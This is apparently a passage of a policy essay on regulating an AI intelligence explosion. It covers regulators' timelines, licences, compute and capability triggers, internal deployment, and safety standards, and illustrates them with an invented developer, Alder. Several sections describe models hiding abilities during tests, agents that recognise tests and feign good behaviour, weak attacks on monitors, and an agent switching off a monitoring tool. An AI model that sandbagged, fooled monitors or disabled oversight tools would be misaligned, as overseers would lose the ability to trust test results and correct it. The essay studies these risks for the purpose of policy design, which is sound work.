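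Employees of several AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes one from OpenAI and another from Google DeepMind, but considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Even some groups that worry about superintelligence want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

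### How far progress could go while a regulator decides

The worked example of an intelligence explosion gives a rough test of whether any of these regimes could keep up. In that example, software quality doubles in 4.5 months at first and then ever faster, until the equation breaks down after about 19 months. If a legal step starts s months after full automation and lasts d months, the number of doublings in the meantime is

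log₂[(19 − s) / (19 − s − d)] / 0.39

The table applies this to procedures from the FRONTIER Act and to the 18-month court case in the story of Alder, assuming that development continues throughout.

| Step | Doublings if it starts at full automation | If it starts a year later | If it starts with the ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verifier's referral to the Secretary of Commerce (72 hours) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
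| A hearing on a provisional order (up to 40 days) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Writing new rules (180 days) | 1.4 | About 7 | Equation breaks down |
| An annual audit cycle | 3.7 | Equation breaks down | Equation breaks down |
| A court ruling (18 months) | About 11 | Equation breaks down | Equation breaks down |

Software quality would rise about 13-fold during an annual audit that began at the same time as the loop, so the auditor would be reporting on models the company had long since replaced.

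An annual audit looks too slow even without an intelligence explosion. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, there are 2.7 doublings in a year. If r were 0.73 and progress were slowing, there would still be about 2.2. With the slower starting rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, and the same acceleration as in the table, there would be about 1.7. So the case against relying on annual audits doesn't depend much on the value of r.

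The shorter deadlines work better. A 72-hour referral is quick enough at any point in the table, and an emergency order can halt work before the hearing. But these deadlines start only when somebody notices the danger. Sanders's office says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July, which is about as long as the ninth doubling. Doubling software quality also doesn't double the danger. A dangerous ability could appear early in one doubling, or not appear for several, so the table shows how out of date a regulator's information would be but not how much harm would follow.

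### Fines, orders, licences and automatic limits

A fine can deter a developer even if the court takes years to impose it, because the developer knows about the penalty beforehand. This is why slow courts don't ruin most business regulation. An intelligence explosion would weaken the deterrent, because a company might reasonably expect to be many times richer by the time it had to pay. It might also expect the government to need its help too much to punish it.

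Emergency orders are much faster, but the work would continue until an official decided to issue one. That official would have a few days to judge a technical question, probably using the developer's own data, while the developer warned that a halt would let a rival take the lead.

Under a licence, a slow regulator causes delay rather than danger. If a developer in the worked example needed a 90-day review after each doubling before starting the next, the nine doublings would take about 41 months instead of 17. Progress would also never exceed about one and a half times today's pace, because doublings would be at least 90 days apart. The reviews would act like the minimum generation time in Ord's proof, which keeps progress finite.

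Licensing only works if the licence applies at the right points. A licence to train a new model does not stop a developer from repeatedly making small improvements to an old one. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring an outside evaluation before a company deploys a model internally. Internal deployment is the step that feeds each improvement back into research.

Another option is to write a limit into law in advance and have it apply automatically. The Future of Life Institute's compute cap is one example. A developer can check before a training run whether it would break the cap, but the cap gets weaker as software improves. After the 3.7 doublings in the first year of the worked example, a run of about 8 × 10^25 operations could produce what used to take 10^27. A compute cap would therefore be least effective during a software-driven explosion, unless it fell over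 time.

Chan and colleagues also mention limits on how much capabilities can increase within a given period, which would deal with this problem directly. A law might require any developer whose software quality had doubled within 90 days to stop using its models for AI research until a reviewer cleared them. At the starting pace in the worked example, a doubling takes about 137 days, so the limit would not apply. It would first apply about nine and a half months after full automation, when progress had reached twice its starting pace. Because the limit would apply automatically, no official would need the courage to impose it, and companies would have little reason to complain if the acceleration never came.

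An automatic limit would be hard to apply because researchers don't agree on how to measure software quality, and the developer would run most of the tests. The developer could choose a benchmark on which its models improved slowly, or spread a large improvement over several reports. A short burst of progress could also trigger the limit when no intelligence explosion was under way. Lawmakers would have to choose the threshold, whether 90 days or another number, before anybody had seen an acceleration. An automatic limit is probably still the best answer to the problem of speed, but it would need outside measurement and a regulator who could adjust the threshold.

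### Pausing particular work at data centres

A regulator could interrupt a company's research loop without shutting down the whole company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with developers and data-centre operators to prepare ways of pausing particular AI research workloads, meaning the computing jobs that run experiments, train new models or operate research agents.

The developer would have to label its jobs by purpose before any emergency. An order would name a type of work, and the operator would save the state of those jobs and stop them. The developer could later resume them from the same point, and its customers could keep using its products during the pause. A workload pause is therefore much cheaper than switching off a data centre and much easier to reverse than deleting a model.

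An order to pause all automated AI research would also avoid the weakness of orders that name a model, because it would apply whichever model was doing the research.

The labels are the weak point because an operator can see how many chips a customer is using and how much power they draw, but may struggle to tell an agent designing an experiment from one answering a customer's question. Some developers also run their own data centres, so the operator would be the company under investigation. ControlAI's compute licence would help, because an operator that hid or mislabelled work could lose its licence to run the chips, but the regulator would still need inspectors or technical checks to detect the violation. A pause would also come too late for any agent that had already copied itself elsewhere, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want certain tests and deployments to run on networks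 with no outside connection.

Stopping the construction of data centres is a much blunter measure. In March 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), that would halt construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. This might slow AI progress over several years, but it would do little about a software-driven intelligence explosion, which by definition runs mostly on chips the company already has.

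### The costs of stopping by default

Any regime that makes developers wait for approval will delay some useful work. Casar points out that his bill would not pause all AI, and says he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Small specialised systems would stay below the threshold of 10^25 operations. But 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example could perform that many in about 28 hours, so the pause would cover nearly all work on large general models.

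The pause might also last much longer than its sponsors intend. It ends only when the new department is fully staffed, and a president or Senate that opposed the department could fail to staff it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm the bureau's first director until July 2013. Congress could put an end date on the pause, but then the companies would have a reason to obstruct the department until that date. It might be better to let an existing agency approve projects one at a time for the first year or two, while the permanent regulator hired its staff.

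False alarms would be common even if the tests were good. Suppose a regulator reviews 50 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and its tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, it would stop about five safe models and 0.9 dangerous ones a year, so more than four-fifths of the models it stopped would be safe.

Five mistakes a year may be acceptable for the sake of catching the dangerous model if a flagged model goes through 30 more days of testing, but not if the regulator deletes the model or dissolves the company. So a regulator should need much less evidence for a short pause than for a permanent sanction. ControlAI and the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill would need to separate the two more clearly than their summaries do.

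Licensing can also protect the companies that already have licences. A large developer can afford lawyers and a compliance department, while a new company may run out of money before it gets an answer. In 2024 several U.S. senators introduced a bill on extreme risks from AI, in which they also asked that new requirements not bar new entrants. This worry is weaker for training runs above 10^26 operations, which only very wealthy companies can attempt, than for ControlAI's compute licence, which starts at roughly 100 chips. A pause raises a different problem, because the leading companies could keep selling their existing models while challengers could not train better ones. The Sanders-Casar bill partly addresses this by requiring a charter to sell advanced AI as well as to build it, but only once the pause is over.

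Due process is hard to reconcile with speed. A company accused of breaking a rule can defend itself before it pays a fine, but one waiting for a licence has already stopped work, even if the regulator is wrong, and may be unable to recover its losses. Lawmakers could require written reasons, a quick appeal and a decision within a fixed time, but they would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If the licence is granted automatically, an overworked regulator will end up approving dangerous systems. If it is refused automatically, the company still cannot work, so the deadline does not protect it from the regulator's delay.

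Automatic limits have an advantage here because developers could challenge them in court when the regulator adopted them, long before anyone had to stop work. Clear numerical limits also help give the fair warning that criminal law requires. A researcher can calculate before training whether a run will exceed 10^25 operations, but may not know until training is over whether the model beats people in most domains. The 20-year sentence would therefore be easier to defend in court for breaking the pause than for breaking the ban on superintelligence.

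## Deciding which developers and systems are covered

Every rule on near-AGI systems needs a trigger, the fact that brings a developer or model under the rule. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute and company size, which are fairly easy to check. But the danger depends on what a model can do and how much of the AI research it has taken over, which are much harder to measure.

### Training compute

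For most language models, a standard approximation gives the training compute:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. (Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count.)

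Suppose Alder, the invented developer, trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the usual threshold of 10^26. With 20 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10^26, and the law would apply.

Alder could not avoid the FRONTIER Act by stopping at 15 trillion tokens and improving the model afterwards. The bill, from the U.S. House of Representatives, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so another 2 × 10^25 operations of either would put the model over the threshold. But the definition does not mention compute used by other models, so if an older, larger model generated the training data, Alder could argue that only the new model's own training counted.

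Alder holds the exact figures. A cloud company knows how many chips Alder rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit. But Alder could split the work between several cloud companies or use its own data centre.

The bigger problem is that efficiency gains quickly weaken the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A year later, a model as good as Alder's 1.2 × 10^26-operation version would need only 4 × 10^25 operations at the slow rate (for example, 500 billion parameters trained on about 13 trillion tokens) and 2 × 10^24 at the fast rate. An ability that first took 10^27 operations would take less than 10^26 after about two years at the slow rate and seven months at the fast one.

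A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary of Commerce only to raise it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures dangerous models, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, which would require a new act of Congress. The sponsors may have wanted to protect small companies as large training runs became ordinary. That aim is reasonable, but the financial tests already provide much of that protection. The EU's AI Act is more flexible because the European Commission can change the threshold and can also designate models that use less compute but have equivalent abilities.

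Compute thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses after training. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute on each answer. None of the threshold laws it surveys bases a duty on the compute used to produce answers.

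*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training compute and running compute, each with a weight. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of another's compute would get the same score if it used a hundred times as much to answer. This score is probably a better guide to ability, but it gives up the main advantage of a training compute trigger, which is that the developer knows the figure in advance. A customer may decide how much compute the model uses to answer, so the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on who was using it.

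There is also little agreement on where to set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four set thresholds, and the level at which they would ban training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism seems too harsh for a light duty such as registration, where a mistake does little harm, but it is a strong objection to making compute the only test for more serious duties.

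### Company size and spending

A developer's size is the easiest trigger to verify, because accountants and tax authorities already examine most of the figures. The FRONTIER Act applies its revenue and spending tests every month and counts affiliated companies together, so a developer can't avoid coverage by putting its research in one subsidiary and its sales in another. AI spending is harder to verify than revenue. It includes security and evaluation as well as training, and a company near the threshold would have some freedom to decide which costs count as AI spending.

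Size is a poor guide to danger, though. When Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said the company would sell nothing before its first superintelligent system. A company that followed such a plan would stay in the bill's lowest tier, however much it spent. Size is more useful for deciding which companies can afford to meet a requirement. An annual audit is a small expense for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI, but it might ruin a start-up.

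### Tested capabilities

A capability trigger applies once a model passes certain tests, such as reproducing a published AI paper or completing engineering tasks that take an expert eight hours. This trigger is much closer to what lawmakers care about. It would cover models that are good at AI research and exclude those that are not, regardless of cost.

The developer usually runs the tests, and the results depend heavily on how it does so. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that scores change with the tools and setup a model gets. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold for coverage could give its model a short time limit and poor tools. Some models may also hide abilities during tests. Tests can also overstate ability, because test questions leak into training data and benchmarks are tidier than real research. Finally, tests can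 become too easy as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that they could no longer measure improvement.

Companies already use capability triggers in their own safety frameworks, but few of these would work as law. The test in OpenAI's 2025 framework was whether a model was like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold for automated research was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which amounts to doubling the pace of progress. As described above, estimates of how much staff productivity would have to rise to double the pace differ by a factor of more than ten. A court would have to resolve this disagreement before it could decide whether a law with that threshold applied.

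Chan and colleagues, in their paper on an intelligence explosion, suggest two ways to choose which companies face the strictest reporting and auditing. The first covers any company whose systems exceed a set level of ability at AI research. The second covers whichever companies are at the frontier. The second rule never goes out of date, but someone has to compare models that the companies have not released.

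A capability trigger also comes too late to govern training, since developers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. They can test partly trained versions, but an ability may appear between tests.

### The share of research done by AI

The most direct trigger for a law about an intelligence explosion would be the share of a developer's research that AI already does, but that share is hard to define. Anthropic's figure of 26% counts only work that AI "leads" under a person's supervision. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that the figure is above 90% if it includes work on which AI "collaborates". A law that applied at 50% would therefore already cover Anthropic under the broader definition, but Anthropic would be well below the threshold under the narrower one.

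Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators of automated research and its effects, intended for use in combination. They did not design them as legal triggers. These six are the most relevant to coverage:

| Indicator | What the company would record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's part |
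| Researchers' time | Hours spent doing research, and hours spent directing and checking AI | Software misses thinking done away from the screen |
| Distribution of compute | How much computing power goes to in-house research agents, training and customers | More efficient agents do more work with less compute |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | It also rises when chips get more expensive |
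| Number of researchers | Headcount by team | It may keep rising until shortly before full automation |
| Permission list | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Approval may be a formality |

Companies already have most of these data, because they track compute carefully given its cost and know what they spend on staff. But outsiders would struggle to check the figures, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention. That would be easy for a company like Alder, whose forty researchers approve the model's plans each morning, because it could report that people make every major decision.

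Many of the indicators also lag behind events, and they may change least during the most important advances. If AI did everything in research except choose its direction, most measures would show high automation, but people would still limit the pace. Automating that last task could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the reported share of automated work.

Bodkin and colleagues add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published figures should lead to limits. Some researchers doubt that anyone can choose one. Bodkin and colleagues quote a person interviewed by Field and colleagues, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. Bodkin and colleagues instead propose asking whether the staff responsible for a piece of research can explain it to an auditor without help from AI, and pausing the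 work if they can't. This avoids the need to choose a percentage, but a legislature would still have to decide which companies must take the test.

### AGI and superintelligence as legal terms

A law could define the systems it covers by the capability that worries lawmakers, rather than by any of these measurements. In the first summary of their ban, Sanders and Casar named systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, and any that someone could easily modify to do so.

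Today's best models write software, translate, draft contracts and solve hard math problems. That is arguably a broad range, so the definition may cover products that millions of people already use. A developer would respond by listing the many things its model does badly. The court would also need to know which people to compare the model with, because most adults can't program and even a mediocre coding model programs better than they do.

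The later wording, which requires a system to outperform people in most domains or tasks, is narrower, but someone still has to list and count the domains. Law, for example, could count as one domain or twenty. A company might also link fifty specialised models and deny that they form one system.

The hardest case is a system that does AI research better than anyone but is poor at nearly everything else. It could start an intelligence explosion. Because it does not outperform people in most domains, though, the ban would cover it only under the other half of the definition, which concerns systems that could destroy or disempower humanity.

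The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill has a stricter definition. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it describes a system that can work on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could modify itself to escape human control. A highly capable system that acted only when asked might not qualify. That possible gap matters less in this bill, because the definition determines what the Department of Energy studies. The Sanders-Casar definition needs to be much more exact because it determines who could go to prison for 20 years.

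### The objection to defining a ban by its outcome

Some campaigners would define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The 2025 essay *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban based on this definition cannot work. A rule has to apply before the harm, but only extinction itself would conclusively prove that a system was covered, and by then it would be too late to enforce the ban.

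The essay accepts that ordinary law is full of vague terms, and that society survives even though courts sometimes get the line between murder and manslaughter wrong. A ban on AGI has less room for error. The lawyer expects it to take the form of product-safety law, in which companies pay fines and operate as close to the legal limit as they can, much as multinationals do with tax. The essay's model is nuclear arms control, which relies on measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. For AI, it suggests banning abilities that would appear before the disaster, perhaps including a system's ability to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

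One reply is that a ban can cover systems capable of harm before they cause any. The Sanders-Casar wording does this, and so did SB 1047 when it prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The law often punishes people for creating a danger even when no harm results. This resolves the logical objection, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that a system could disempower humanity, and the evidence would come from flawed capability tests.

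The vagueness of a ban might also deter people. If the penalty is prison, a cautious company will avoid any work that might be illegal, and many researchers would not want to work on something their government had outlawed. But vagueness would restrain the most careful developers more than the others, and it is hard to reconcile with criminal law's requirement of fair warning about what is prohibited.

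The nuclear comparison is weak too, because "deception" is much harder to define than a quantity of plutonium, which can be measured the same way in any laboratory. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also doesn't fall threefold every year. The Sanders-Casar bill already follows part of the essay's advice. According to Roll Call, its list of forbidden "precursor" abilities includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That ability is easier to test for than the others, but any good chemistry model might help a little, so the law would have to specify how much help is too much.

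The lawyer is right that a ban needs measurable precursors, but that doesn't mean anyone can write a good list of them yet. Until someone does, it is safer to use a broad definition to justify investigating a company than to define a crime.

### Models that stay inside the company

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if the duty begins only when a company releases the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the problem to product law, which assumes that a company develops something before selling it and that the danger starts with the sale. But a company can use an AI system internally every day while still developing it. The internal version may also be more dangerous than the public one, because companies often use models in-house that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and may let them edit code or launch training runs.

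California and New York both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it releases the model. Their laws separately require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". Alder's model writes nearly all of the company's code, which surely counts, but Alder could dispute when that use became extensive.

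The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over code, data and the models themselves on request, even if they have released nothing. But the department has to know which companies to ask, and most of the information that would show a company had built such a model is information the department would have to request. New York's law partly avoids this problem by making large developers register, though the register will list only companies, not their unreleased models.

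The law in Europe is less clear. Kwon and Casper think that the AI Act probably covers internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. They also read its exemption for scientific research as too narrow to protect commercial model development. That reading would help the Commission against OpenAI and Anthropic, but no court has tested it. Even if it is right, the detailed report on a model's abilities is due only when the model goes on the market.

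Internal systems also change too gradually for rules that depend on a single event. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be a very different system, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use more fully, but it has a similar gap. A developer may have to make a new disclosure after a "substantial modification", which the act defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed. It defines "deploy" as giving access to outsiders, so a developer could make its in-house research model far more capable without making a substantial modification. The regular reports on internal risks might reveal the change, but up to three months later.

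A better trigger for internal use would be giving a model permission to launch training runs or change important code without human approval, a step the developer already has to record. A law could require the developer to notify the regulator before granting such permissions and to get an outside evaluation before granting the most dangerous ones. Alder could still have a person approve everything without reading it, so inspectors would need to see how long approvals took and how often people refused.

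### Combining the triggers

How a law combines its triggers can matter as much as which triggers it uses. If the FRONTIER Act required companies to meet either of its two financial tests instead of both, it would cover a company that spends heavily but has no revenue, but it would also cover more harmless companies.

The test for coverage should depend on how burdensome the duty is. Registration is a small burden, so a law could require it of any developer that passes either a low compute threshold or a spending threshold, with no revenue test. The regulator would then know which companies to ask about unreleased models. Outside evaluations and limits on internal use are more burdensome, and should depend on the models' tested ability at AI research or on the permissions the developer gives them. A developer could still misreport either of those, but the regulator would already know that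 the developer existed.

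## What would count as adequate safety work

A court or regulator needs a way to tell whether a developer covered by the law has done good enough safety work. Lawmakers, campaigners and scientists have suggested five standards.

| Standard | Where it comes from | What the developer produces | What a court or regulator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow your own published framework | California and New York laws | The framework, and records of how staff applied it | Whether the records match the promises |
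| Take reasonable care | Ordinary negligence law | Evidence of what it knew and which precautions it took | Whether a careful developer would have done more |
| Show that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | FRONTIER Act | Estimates of both | The data and methods behind the estimates |
| Prove that risk is below a numerical limit | Future of Life Institute's tiers | A probability, with the argument for it | Whether the number follows from the evidence |
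| Spend a fixed share on safety | A 2024 call by AI scientists | Accounts | Where the money went |

A developer could satisfy any of these without making anyone safer, but it would go about it differently in each case.

### The developer's own framework

A law that makes developers follow their own frameworks encourages them to make vague promises and to keep their more ambitious ones in a separate document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays two complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. The first is that the company's main safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. The second is that Anthropic was the first developer to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin says contains nothing binding about internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended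 both changes as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, because a promise can become unsuitable as models change. But a company with two policies could break the stronger one without breaking a law that enforced only the weaker one.

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, a large developer could rewrite its framework at any time, as long as the new version met the minimum requirements. It would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change, but nobody would have to accept the justification.

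Even an honest developer may not know whether it has met its safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that defines a "high" capability as one that would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Two engineers could easily disagree about whether a model fits that description. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models from July 2026 was low. But even with extensive access to the company's private data, METR could say only that it was plausible the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

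### Reasonable care

Negligence law asks what a sensible person would have done in the defendant's position. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the accident it would prevent and L is the loss.

Suppose Alder could monitor its security tests for $2 million a year, and this would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The monitoring would prevent an expected loss of $5 million a year, so Alder would be careless to omit it. If the monitoring only cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and Alder could reasonably do without it. Nobody can measure such small probabilities for a new kind of AI system, so a court would have to rely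 heavily on expert witnesses and on what other developers do.

Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand found a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. By the same reasoning, OpenAI might have been careless not to monitor its security tests even if none of its rivals monitored theirs.

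A court would still need to know which precautions were available and how well they worked, and the companies themselves know little about this. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private. They learn about one another's safety work mainly from public reports, which usually leave out the practical details. So there isn't yet much of an industry standard for a court to apply.

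A developer that wanted to look careful could commission reports, hire respected advisers and keep minutes showing that senior staff had discussed every danger. This might help it greatly in court without changing the model. The standard's one real advantage is that courts can expect more of developers as methods improve, without waiting for a new statute.

### Benefits and catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act's standard for the largest developers weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. The result can depend on whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 3%, and no test available today can distinguish the two. Suppose Alder expects its model to bring benefits worth $200 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, because the expected loss is $100 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, because the expected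 loss is $300 billion.

Alder could also pass the bill's test without making very cheap improvements. If $1 million of extra monitoring would halve the 1% risk, it would prevent an expected loss of $50 billion. Hand's formula would require the monitoring, but the bill's test would not, because the benefits already exceed the risk.

Alder could pass most easily by raising its estimate of the benefits. It could also look for a lenient verifier, since each applicant for a verifier's licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The government has to approve them, but two approved methods could still produce different results for the same model.

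### A numerical limit

A stricter law would set a maximum probability of catastrophe and require the developer to prove that its system was below that limit. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) argues that companies' own safety policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because development continues until somebody shows that a model is dangerous, whereas companies in other high-risk industries have to show that their plans are safe. Under the stricter law, as with a licence, uncertainty about the danger would stop the work.

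Developers have little practice at stating risks as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and use those as a proxy for risk, without saying how likely or severe the harm would be. The framework with the "high" capability level quoted above scored 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers.

Testing alone could not come close to showing that a system is as safe as a law might require. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Suppose the law allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and Alder's research agent does a million tasks a year. The chance per task then has to be below about 1 in 10 billion. Showing this would take about 30 billion tests without a failure, which is as many tasks as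 the agent does in 30,000 years. The agent would also have to behave the same way in the tests as it does at work.

Alder would therefore have to multiply several estimates. It might put the chance that the agent attempts something catastrophic during the year at 1%, the chance that monitoring misses the attempt at 10%, and the chance that nobody can stop it afterwards at 10%. The result is 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit. But an agent able to plan a catastrophe is probably also good at avoiding monitors and resisting attempts to stop it. If the last two figures were each 50%, the risk would be 1 in 400, or 25 times the limit.

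The calculation would also omit any disaster that nobody had thought of, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes as the central weakness of current risk analysis. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios while a separate group estimates their likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. This would probably produce a longer and better list of possible disasters, but nobody would know whether it was complete.

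A developer that failed to meet the limit could change what it measured. Many AI companies assess "marginal risk", the extra risk compared with some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If Alder compares its new model with Birch's latest one, and Birch then compares its next model with Alder's, each release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising. To prevent this, the statute would have to limit total risk.

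### A safety case for a research agent

A developer could use a safety case to organise its evidence under any of these standards except the spending share. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were first formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. British offshore oil companies now have to write them too.

Suppose Alder makes the claim that its research agent cannot cause a catastrophe during the next three months of work inside the company. Its safety case might look like this:

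| Supporting argument | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the ability | It failed tests of hacking, weapons design and copying itself to other computers | It may have failed on purpose |
| The agent would not try | It behaved well in thousands of staged temptations | It may have recognised the tests |
| Alder would stop it | Monitors caught 95% of the attacks that staff told the agent to attempt | It may not have tried its hardest, and it has already switched off one monitoring tool |
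| Alder has considered every route to a catastrophe | Outside experts reviewed the list | They may all have missed the same thing |

If Alder has considered every route, any one of the agent's lack of ability, its good behaviour or Alder's monitoring would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The case looks strong because all three protections would have to fail at once. Its weakest part is the assumption, shared by the arguments for all three, that the agent behaves in tests as it would in real work. An agent that recognised tests could hide its abilities, resist every temptation and make only feeble attacks on the monitors, which would undermine all three arguments together.

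Real safety arguments have the same weakness. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that a model's awareness of tests might weaken the evidence of its good behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) through eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

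Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases depend too much on tests of finished models. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. A proper safety case would begin before training and continue until the developer retired the system. Alder would have to record why it chose its training methods, consider whether any of them might teach the agent to avoid monitoring, and reopen the case when the agent switched off the tool. An inspector could check such decisions more easily than the agent's motives.

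Without this kind of work, a safety case can turn into what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the company already wanted to do. A law could make this less likely by letting the regulator choose some of the tests and requiring the developer to state in advance what evidence would invalidate its case.

### A third of the research budget

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

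Whether a company meets this target depends largely on what counts as safety. Suppose Alder divides its $10 billion like this:

| Invented research spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | 2.0 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities and monitoring agents | 0.5 |
| Security against theft | 0.4 |
| Research on understanding and controlling models | 0.4 |
| Filters against misuse | 0.3 |
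| All other research and training | 6.4 |

If everything except the last row counts, Alder spends $3.6 billion on safety, or 36% of its budget, and complies. If instruction training doesn't count, it spends $1.6 billion, about $1.7 billion too little. If only research on understanding and controlling models counts, it spends 4% of its budget.

The law should probably not count instruction training as safety work. Few customers would pay for a system that ignores their instructions, so developers such as Alder would do most of this training even if they cared nothing about safety. The training also makes a model more useful to criminals. There is still a decent case for counting it, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions could delete a hospital's records, and people can't control a system that ignores them. In principle, the law should count only what a company would not have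 spent for commercial reasons, but no auditor can check what a company would have done. A published list of qualifying activities, with instruction training left off, would be cruder but much easier to enforce.

If instruction training doesn't count as safety work, Alder could bring safety spending to a third of its budget by moving $1.7 billion out of its other work, which would slow the development of new abilities. Or it could keep its other spending at $8.4 billion and raise safety spending from $1.6 billion to $4.2 billion, for a total budget of $12.6 billion. The second choice would give the public more safety research without slowing that development.

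Alder could also waste the money. It could run the same test ten thousand times, or charge its safety team double for using the company's own chips. It could also spend the full third on real safety research while leaving its security tests unmonitored, as OpenAI's were before the Hugging Face break-in. A spending rule is therefore a poor test of whether a particular model is safe. It could still be a useful addition to other rules, because applying it doesn't require agreement on how dangerous a model is. As AI takes over research, lawmakers could require the same share of the computing power that runs automated researchers to go to safety work.

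### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has come closer than most developers to showing what evidence a strict standard would require, because it has published several arguments that its models pose little risk and let METR criticise them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an early example, written as practice for obligations that the company's own safety policy might later impose. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

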